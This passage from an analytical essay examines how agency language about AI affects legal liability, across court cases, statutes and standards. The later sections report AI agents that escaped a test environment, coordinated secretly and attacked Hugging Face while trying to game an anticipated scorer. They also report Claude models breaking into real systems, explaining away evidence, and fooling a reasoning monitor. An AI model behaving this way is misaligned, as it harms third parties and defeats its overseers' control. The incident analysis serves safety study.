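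Rivers called the submission remarkable and treated the chatbot as part of the website, writing that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page. The rest of the decision applies the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. Rivers found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and caused the customer a loss through reasonable reliance on it. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

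The misattributed quotation then reached the California legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI defences, *AB 316* (2025), repeats the press account as its example of a defendant blaming the AI. The committee acknowledged that no defendant was known to have succeeded with such a defence, but legislators passed the bill as a precaution. The resulting law, California *Civil Code section 1714.46*, has applied since 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

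Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would exclude relevant evidence about how a system behaved. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the ban as "narrow but targeted".

Suppose a care robot mistakes a shadow for a step, stops suddenly and trips a patient. In California, its manufacturer cannot argue that the robot caused the fall autonomously. But it can still argue from much the same facts that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, so the statute leaves most of the defense available in different words. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, accepted that the law would not make a victim's case easier to prove.

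The statute also leaves a Californian manufacturer free to blame the user or the victim instead, as some of the mock jurors did. But California reduces a victim's compensation in proportion to the victim's share of the fault, rather than denying it altogether.

### Descriptions that widened liability

Plaintiffs use agency wording too, and so far they have had more success with it than defendants.

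Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday replied that federal discrimination law did not cover it because it was only a software vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed and let Mobley's claims of unintentional discrimination go ahead.

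Judge Rita Lin started with the statutes, which define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeal courts elsewhere had held that an outside company can count as an agent if an employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as hiring. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday's tools. He pointed to Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", and to a rejection he received at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

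The legal agent in this argument is Workday, the company. Its software's functions are evidence of what employers delegated to it, which is why Lin distinguished Workday from the makers of simpler tools. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's vendor would not be an agent, because the spreadsheet would not be "participating in the determination of which employees to hire". Lin did not ask whether Workday's tools understood anything. She found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes between delegating a function to an automated agent and to a human one.

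At the hearing, Lin also asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers would not know, so they could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable as their agent, as Workday argued, it appeared that nobody would be liable.

The order was about whether Mobley had a case to argue, so Lin assumed his allegations were true. She dismissed his claims that Workday discriminated on purpose and that it was an employment agency. In June 2026 she ruled that the company must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Mobley wants to show that Workday's software takes part in hiring decisions, while Workday denies that its tools make them. This is the reverse of what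 critics of agency wording predict.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached that assessment, the agency gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only passed on information and that its business customers made the decisions.

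With some exceptions, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It also entitles them to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. If the lender alone had made the decision, OQ would have had a right to an explanation only from it, even though only the other company knew how the score worked.

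In December 2023 the court closed this gap by ruling that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused loans to consumers with low scores in almost all cases. The ruling awarded OQ no damages, and the German court still had to decide whether an exception in national law protected SCHUFA.

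In this case, calling the score a decision gave SCHUFA duties that it had denied having. But a credit score isn't an agent, even in the technical sense. The court asked how the score affected OQ's application, which a tester could investigate by comparing scores with lenders' answers.

### Naming someone to answer for the machine

Road law has had to go further in attributing agency to machines, because traffic rules assume that every vehicle has a driver. Since 2019, Florida's traffic law has treated an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator while the system is engaged, whether or not anyone is in the car. This relieves a passenger of the driver's duties, but it does not specify who should pay the fine if the car runs a red light. Texas legislators had avoided this problem in 2017 by making the system's owner the operator for the purposes of traffic law.

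In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because their procedure required a human driver. Since July 2026, state law has let police send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead. Even before that change, people injured in a crash could sue the company under ordinary negligence or product liability law.

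The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives "autonomously" a definition that an inspector could apply. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it, and if no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The Act then makes different people answer for different matters:

- An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, must ensure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally, and the government can fine it if it does not.
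- A "user-in-charge", who sits in the vehicle and can take over, is immune from prosecution for the way it drives itself but remains responsible for matters such as insurance.
- If a vehicle needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

Under an earlier British law, from 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while "driving itself", the insurer must pay the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

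The phrase "driving itself" therefore shifts responsibility away from the person in the driver's seat and towards companies, because Parliament specified who should be responsible. The 2024 Act also makes it an offence for a business to market a vehicle in ways likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself safely without monitoring. This is one of the few laws that directly punish misleading agency wording. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

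Contract law has used such language for longer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that almost every American state has adopted, calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent". Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knows about it. But the official commentary describes an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results, and more than 25 years of using the term has not made programs liable for their owners' contracts.

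The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) avoided the word "agent" in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in 2024 for states to copy. The model law refers to "automated systems" that carry out actions. It attributes an action to the party that used the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. An unexpected result alone does not change this. If a hospital's purchasing program orders 10,000 wheelchairs instead of ten, the hospital cannot escape the contract merely by blaming the program. But the supplier may not rely on the order if the hospital could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the hospital did not expect it.

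That exception depends on what a party knew, which is awkward if only programs took part in the deal. Singapore's Court of Appeal addressed this in 2020, in a dispute between B2C2, a trading firm, and Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange. After a fault on the exchange, B2C2's program sold ether for about 250 times its market price. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they had resulted from a mistake that B2C2 knew about. The majority assessed the knowledge of the programmer who had written B2C2's software, not of the software itself. They found that he had not known of any such mistake, and Quoine lost. The court stressed that the program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. A judge would learn much less about a language-model agent from its programmer's state of mind.

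### Liability without fault

A defendant has less to gain from blaming the machine if the victim doesn't have to prove fault. Since 1985, manufacturers in the EU have been liable for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless. A revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier ones.

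A victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court assessing this must consider the effect of any ability to continue learning after the sale. Under the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. In the EU, somebody would therefore usually be legally responsible for harm caused by Andreas Matthias's learning machine, whose makers can no longer predict what it will do, even if nobody deserved moral blame.

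Manufacturers still have some defences against liability. One applies if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The manufacturer of an AI system could argue that unpredictable behaviour is such a defect. The passage about unexpected behaviour counts against that argument, but it is in a recital, and the courts have not yet decided such a case.

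The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. Once a victim has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant information. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that it is likely.

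However, the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses by themselves. A patient injured by the care robot can therefore claim under the directive, but an applicant unfairly rejected by the hiring software can't.

In 2022, the European Commission had proposed a second law for claims like the applicant's, the AI Liability Directive. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, including those against employers and other users of AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. They could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The applicant would still have had to show that the employer or the provider had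 breached a duty of care, but might not have had to show how the breach led to a low ranking.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal is a real but limited loss for victims, since the proposal would not have created strict liability, and EU discrimination law already shifts part of the burden of proof once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination. But an applicant who can't see how the software ranked the candidates may find it hard to establish such facts.

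### Whether OpenAI could foresee what its agents did

A California lawsuit may show how far a defendant can argue that nobody could have foreseen an AI system's behaviour. On 16 November 2026, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack in which the company's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. It wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

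Agency language does not always protect developers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that "autonomous AI 'agents'" "launched a cyberattack", and a sentence later refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". The state's lawyers evidently see no conflict between the two descriptions. They do object to calling the systems "rogue", a term they associate with science fiction, because it suggests that the attack came from nowhere.

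The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, with their usual protections removed, in an environment they could escape from. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody alleges that OpenAI planned the attack.

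Whether the attack was foreseeable depends partly on how one describes it. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that hundreds of agents would cooperate to attack this company that week, but it would have been much easier to predict that some agents might escape from a weak test environment and break into someone else's computers. California courts tend to use the more general description in negligence cases. In 1983 the state's Supreme Court let a man sue over the placement of a telephone booth in which a car had hit him, and held that the general character of an event must be foreseeable, not its precise details. Bonta's claims are not for negligence, so a judge could take a different approach.

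OpenAI says it has made an extensive effort to understand and address such behaviour. Its spokesman also objected that the suit singles the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This might help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors. But if the labs had identified the problem before July, OpenAI would also find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

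The ban on the autonomy defence may not cover this suit, because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and the plaintiff here is the state. It fits an earlier suit better, brought by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit that says it had to divert work and money to respond to the attack. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group accuses the agents of "knowingly" entering Hugging Face's systems without permission. This accusation attributes a mental state to software in order to make its developer liable. The group also alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access knowingly or through wilful blindness, which would let a judge follow the Singapore court's approach and look for knowledge only in people.

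### The verb or the liability clause

The table summarises what each text or party attributed to a system and whether it affected the result.

| Case or law | What the system supposedly did | Who answers for it | Did the attribution matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | Gave information for which the airline was not liable | Air Canada | No, the tribunal rejected it |
| California's AB 316 | Caused harm autonomously | Unchanged; other law decides | No, defendants may not rely on it |
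| Workday | Took part in rejecting applicants | Possibly Workday, alongside employers | Yes, it kept Workday in the case |
| SCHUFA | Produced a score that counts as a decision | SCHUFA, for duties under data protection law | Yes, it extended those duties to SCHUFA |
| Florida traffic law | Operated the car | The provision names nobody | Yes, it relieved the passenger |
| UK vehicle laws | Drove itself | The authorised entity, the operator or the insurer | Yes, it triggers their duties |
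| UNCITRAL model law | Carried out an action | The party that used the system | No |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Developed unexpected behaviour | The manufacturer, if the product is defective | Little, the manufacturer remains liable |

The verb a law uses is a poor guide to who is liable. "Operated the car" and "drove itself" mean nearly the same thing, but the British laws settle who is responsible for a traffic offence and the Florida provision doesn't. Changing the verb would not settle this in Florida, but naming the responsible party, as Texas did, would settle it even if the verb stayed the same.

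The clause that names who is liable predicts the outcome much better than the wording that describes the AI. In the Workday case, the relevant words were "any agent", which legislators wrote decades before anyone sold AI hiring software. Air Canada's customer needed no special clause, because the general law on misleading statements already applied to the company.

The verb still matters. Legislators and judges often make somebody's duty depend on whether a system fits a description, as with "driving itself" or SCHUFA's "decision", though nobody in these cases had to prove that a machine was a moral agent. If the description is vague, the parties will dispute it, and a company can try to avoid the duty by denying that its system fits. A good description is one that a court can check, such as whether anyone had to monitor the car.

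The fourth premise is mostly false as a claim about law. No court in these cases excused a company from liability because its system had acted autonomously. The evidence is limited, though, because a small-claims tribunal decided the Air Canada case, the Workday order came before any trial, and courts have hardly begun to apply the newest laws.

### Proof, causation and several suppliers

Naming a liable party doesn't help a victim who can't prove the rest of the case. Workday's defense now focuses on what applicants can prove. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the suit, and in November 2026 the company asked Lin to stop them from suing as a group. It says there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored or screened most of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). An applicant usually sees only the rejection,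 while Workday and its customers hold the records that could show whether a feature was switched on.

Causation is even harder to establish. Workday says that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, whatever software the employer uses. A better test would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants for similar jobs, with the feature on and off. But the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include applicants' ages, and their expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

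Responsibility may also be divided among several suppliers. Two companies built the three disputed features, using different training data, and each employer chose whether and how to use them. Workday argues that a court would therefore have to decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an employer's agent. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If she accepts the argument, applicants could still sue individually, but few could afford to hire an expert to examine the software over one job.

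The revised EU directive deals with this better for injuries. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies must divide the cost among themselves. A patient injured by a robot would not need to know whether the fault lay in the camera, the model or the software connecting them. For discrimination and financial losses, victims depend on national law, which may protect them less.

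Court records also leave out people who never sued. Claims Journal reports little litigation over hiring software, and says experts think one reason may be that many applicants don't know when an employer uses it. Others may know, but hear that "the system decided" and conclude that there is nobody to sue. If agency wording protects companies in this way, it does so by discouraging lawsuits, and you could not detect that effect by reading even a well-drafted liability clause.

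## When agency wording describes a system accurately

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face. An engineer who wants to prevent another attack has to ask what the agents were trying to do, and that question is hard to answer without saying that they wanted or believed something. Daniel Dennett offers the best argument for keeping some of these verbs, which critics of agency wording distrust. His idea also underlies one of the measures of goal-directedness described earlier.

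### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we use its physical state and the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we rely on what somebody built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as if it had beliefs and goals, and expect it to do whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* summarises Dennett as saying that the intentional stance is the most effective way to predict and explain what some systems do.

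The argument has five steps:

1. People often need to predict what a complex system will do.
2. For some systems, nobody can work out a prediction from the mechanism in time, even if it is possible in principle.
3. Attributing goals and beliefs to such a system gives quick predictions that are mostly right.
4. A description that keeps predicting correctly, even in new situations, has found a real pattern in the system's behaviour.
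5. Describing a system by its goals is therefore justified when it predicts behaviour better than describing its mechanism does.

Someone playing against a chess program cannot trace its calculations, but by treating it as trying to win, they can safely predict that it will take an undefended queen. Treating a thermostat as having a goal also works, but it adds nothing because the thermostat's behavior is easy to predict from its mechanism.

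The fourth step is the most open to dispute, since a description can predict well without being true. This hardly matters to a safety engineer, who would still benefit from an untrue description if it correctly predicted break-ins.

The argument justifies predicting and explaining behaviour but not assigning blame, because none of its steps involves moral understanding. For example, nobody thinks the chess program is cruel when it beats beginners.

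### What the agents in the Hugging Face attack wanted

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI for six days and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning.

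The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into that way. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

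Within hours of starting the board, the agents worked out how to generate correct flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a check, but the agents spent days trying to fool the one they expected, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

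A false belief explains this well. Someone who knew only how OpenAI's scoring program actually worked would have expected the agents to submit their flags and stop. The belief also explains why agents warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, since they thought seeing it would disqualify them.

Describing the agents by their goal would also have helped predict what happened after an earlier repair. On 4 July, agents' heavy use of an internal software store caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, fixed a weakness that had given agents administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages agents had left there. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents still had impossible tasks and a reason to look for help, and by the next day they were communicating through the store again.

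Wijk and colleagues also tried to count how many agents had each motive. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. These figures are rough because the researchers had too much material to read and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

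The evidence about what the agents knew is clearer. In the transcripts, agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. The transcripts contradict Fortune (2026), which had reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. Whether an agent knows it is out of bounds matters for prevention, because clearer instructions might stop one that does not know but may do little to stop one that knows and carries on.

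The investigators sometimes use stronger wording than they need. Wijk and colleagues use the term "peer altruism" because agents sometimes ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing so that others could learn from the result. But many of these agents thought they had already disqualified themselves and had little to lose. According to one researcher, OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators could make the same prediction without praising the agents by writing that "agents often risk their own task when other agents ask them to".

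### What Claude believed

Anthropic changed its description of its own incidents within six weeks. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Forkast quotes the company as calling this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the main fault lay in the testing set-up rather than in the model's dispositions. Claude's prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes this in almost purely mechanical terms, stating that the models "accessed the internet due to a misconfiguration".

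In September, Anthropic published an alignment assessment that withdrew the July interpretation and added a fourth incident. The company said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the incidents to two faults in the models: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify one's actions) and recklessness (a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm).

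In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously taking an unjustified risk, and it can be grounds for punishment. Anthropic's definition of recklessness doesn't require consciousness, and testers can look for the tendency it describes. In simulated exercises, the model Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5. The percentages themselves may not apply to real systems, partly because models that concluded they were in a simulation were right.

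The researchers also tested what the models believed. They took the transcript of an incident, changed the evidence at a chosen point, and let the model continue from there many times. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. The table shows how often it acted against the company's system after each change.

| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real system |
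|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Added a record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| Added a notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of them only reading data |
| Added an operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, so further proof that it was real did not change the model's behavior, but evidence about permission did. The explanation "It attacked because it took itself to have permission" uses agency wording and predicts these results.

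The same method undermined Mythos 5's account of itself. The model had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, the model repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated. When the researchers added evidence that the internet was real, shortly before the model committed to this plan, it said the internet was real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, as often as before. If a belief in the simulation had been guiding the model, weakening that belief should have changed what it did. The model dropped its original route only when told outright that the server was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

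A less mental description works better here. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the task was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", meaning that the model tends to continue whatever it is already doing. Dennett's condition is a comparison between descriptions, so it can support talk of belief for one model and count against it for another.

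The comparison also helps avoid undeserved praise. An internal research model broke into a third party's system, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When the researchers reran the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop is weak evidence of conscience.

Taking a model at its word can be dangerous. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning hidden, it flagged about half. Under the intentional stance, the beliefs attributed to a system have to fit what it does, so no one is required to accept the system's own account of them. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief,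 but the rerun experiments are informative whichever of them was right.

### Whom the reports hold responsible

Wijk and colleagues do not say who was to blame for the attack on Hugging Face. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. They do find that the impossible tasks contributed, and they record OpenAI's decision to restart the tests. But agents are the subject of most of their sentences, and a reader who read only those sentences might overlook the company.

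OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the underlying behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, but when OpenAI's report turns to remedies, the grammatical subject changes from the agents to the company. The headings of its plan of action begin with the company's name, as in "OpenAI is hardening the security of its research infrastructure".

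Anthropic says the immediate cause was the configuration error in an environment that an outside partner had built. It also blames its own testing, which did not reveal how badly the models might behave, and a training decision. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. Staff found the second version more usable, so Anthropic released it. It now calls leaving out those exercises a mistake.

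The mechanical description in July had directed attention to a contractor's network settings. When Anthropic later called the model reckless, this raised the question of how it had become reckless, and the answer involved Anthropic's own choices. In this case, agency wording therefore drew more attention to the developer's responsibility. One company's report cannot establish a general rule, and a less candid company could have called its model reckless without explaining how it became so.

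### Two opposite criticisms

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that words such as "lie", "scheme" and "want" could imply agency where none exists. On this view, AI systems have no intent or understanding, and a phrase like "AI makes a decision" hides people's choices of data, objectives and thresholds. The commentary recommends that laws use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "optimize", and keep "decide" for human or institutional acts with legal or material effects.

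This is good advice for the laws and procurement documents Brookings has in mind. It works less well for the incidents, which became public after the commentary appeared in May. Brookings says that AI systems do not choose their objectives. OpenAI did choose the overall objective, a passing score, but nobody assigned the agents the intermediate goals of studying the scorer or recruiting one another. Those intermediate goals led to the attack. Replacing "wanted" with "optimized" would not remove the goal, because the writer would still have to say what the agents were optimizing for.

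Brookings also complains that "hallucination" lumps together very different faults, and the same could be said of "recklessness". Opus 4.7 failed to check whether it had permission, while Mythos 5 explained away evidence that its target was real. An engineer would need to know which fault occurred, because the remedies differ. TechSpot's phrase "went rogue" is worse, because according to Anthropic its models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given.

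*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) makes the opposite criticism, that companies, regulators and clinicians use the charge of anthropomorphism to dismiss what users say about their own experience. When OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in 2026, the change affected an estimated 800,000 users, and many objected. Bye and Kuhlmann say that others treated these objections as symptoms of dependency instead of asking what the users had lost. They accept that some chatbots exploit lonely people, and they take no position on whether users interpret the systems correctly. They argue that institutions should presume users competent and need evidence before overruling them.

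The principle is fair and applies beyond companionship. In July, anyone who called Claude reckless could have been told that they were mistaking a configuration error for a character flaw. Anthropic's own experiments later supported the word "reckless", at least as Anthropic defines it. But the principle applies more strongly to some statements than to others. A user is the best authority on what a conversation meant to them, but anyone can test a claim about what the system will do next, and neither the user's sincerity nor the company's standing settles whether that claim is true.

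### Hazards, requirements and duties

Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote in July that "OpenAI accidentally exploited Hugging Face" when one of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the platform. The sentence has two agents, the company and the model. An accurate account needs both, because the company is accountable for the attack and the model's behaviour explains how it happened.

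Accident investigators have long separated unsafe acts, such as a pilot's error, from the conditions that made them likely. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) draws on a scheme of this kind that Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for aviation. An investigator can record what the pilot did and still ask whether the airline should have changed the training or the roster.

Agency wording can therefore be right in one part of a document and wrong in another. Suppose a hospital is buying an AI agent that books appointments:

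| Kind of sentence | Example | What the hospital needs from it | Does agency wording work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a hazard | "If the agent cannot complete a booking, it looks for other people's passwords" | A warning of what could happen | Yes, if tests support it |
| Requirement | "The agent must not be reckless" | A limit that an assessor can check | No, it sets no limit |
| Allocation of duties | "The agent is responsible for staying within its permissions" | Someone who can correct mistakes and pay for harm | No, it names nobody who can |

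The hazard description is useful because it covers routes that nobody has thought of yet. The hospital could use a list of known technical weaknesses to decide what to fix, but would not learn from it that the agent will probably try other routes.

Such a description assigns no duties, but it could later be used as evidence that the provider could foresee a break-in, which is the point in dispute in California's suit against OpenAI. Providers therefore have a reason to prefer "misconfiguration" in their own records, and regulators have a reason to ask what the system was trying to do.

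## Testable requirements in place of agency wording

A hospital that buys a booking agent can't enforce a clause against recklessness, so it needs a clause that sets a limit. Engineers have written parts of such clauses for cars and other machines, mainly by describing the machine's task and operating conditions rather than its character.

### How the car industry dropped "autonomous"

SAE International, an association of engineers, has published a standard on driving automation, J3016, since 2014. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the fourth version, sorts driving features into six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). One of its stated aims is to "avoid or define ambiguous terms", and SAE International treats "autonomous" as a term to avoid. An engineer told the association's magazine, SAE Update (2022), that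 SAE International has done so "right from day one".

The committee's first reason was that people use "autonomous" inconsistently. Some apply it only to Level 5 cars, others apply it to every level, and some American state laws apply it to about Level 3 and above. The second reason was that lawyers use "autonomy" to mean self-governance, but even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and its user's commands.

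J3016 replaces the word with three definitions. The dynamic driving task is the "real-time operational and tactical functions" of driving in traffic (quoted in ANSI, 2018), which include steering and braking but not choosing a destination. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work. Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves those conditions. SAE International (2016) defined it as the user or the system either taking over the driving task or achieving a "minimal risk condition", such as stopping at the roadside.

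An inspector could not test the statement "the car drives autonomously" because it doesn't specify what the car should do or under what conditions. Suppose instead that a manufacturer says a feature drives on dry motorways at up to 60 km/h and prompts the driver to take over if it starts to rain. An inspector can wet the road and check whether the prompt comes and how much time it leaves the driver.

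SAE kept some agency wording, counting the driving automation system as one of three "primary actors" in driving, along with the human user and the rest of the vehicle. BSI (2023), the British standards body, keeps the term "self-driving" in its vocabulary because the public understands it best, and defines it the same way as "automated driving". Both choices are harmless because a reader can look up exactly which functions the machine performs.

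A more important limitation is that J3016 classifies features by the role each actor is designed to have, regardless of what the actor actually does. For example, a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control "still has the role of driver". This classification is useful for allocating duties, but it gives no evidence that anyone performs them. The levels also set no maximum crash rate, so a car could drive badly and still be Level 4.

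Article 14 of the AI Act ties human oversight to a system's "level of autonomy" but doesn't define that term. The requirement would be clearer if providers listed the tasks the system performs, the conditions it is designed for, and who takes over outside those conditions.

### Transparency levels and value requirements

The IEEE has turned two ideas from *Ethically Aligned Design* into standards. IEEE 7001 (2021) sets separate transparency levels, from 0 to 5, for users, the wider public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other experts in legal disputes. For users, the lowest levels require information and training material. At Level 3, users can ask for a short explanation of what the system just did, which is the "why-did-you-do-that" button from the earlier guideline. At Level 4, they can also ask what the system would do in a situation they describe.

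A tester can establish whether a robot has such a function by pressing the button. The separate scales also help, because an explanation that satisfies a nursing home resident would be useless to an investigator, who needs a data recording. But someone still has to choose which level a product must reach. A working button may also give a false explanation, so a buyer would need a second test to check whether the explanation is true.

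IEEE 7000, also from 2021, covers the step before testing. It describes how a development team can identify the values a product affects, rank them, and turn them into requirements that engineers can implement. A team designing a care robot might learn from residents that they value privacy, translate this into "no one outside the care team sees bedroom video", and then specify that the robot deletes such video after 24 hours, which an auditor can check.

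The difficult step is turning privacy into a specific figure such as 24 hours. IEEE 7000 requires the team to do this deliberately and record it, but supplies no figure. Two teams could follow the process faithfully, and one could arrive at 24 hours and the other at 30 days. Conformity therefore shows that a firm considered the residents' values, but an outsider has to read the resulting requirements to see what protection the residents get.

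### The European standards in late 2026

The harmonised standards for the AI Act are supposed to supply much of this detail for high-risk systems, but only EN 18286, on quality management, is finished. CEN-CENELEC says it corresponds to Article 17 of the Act, so following it creates no presumption that a system is accurate or that people can oversee it.

Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed the drafts in July, including standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and the accuracy of computer vision. It also lists a finished standard, EN 18274, on the competence of professional AI ethicists. Assessing a person's competence in ethics is more familiar than assessing a machine's.

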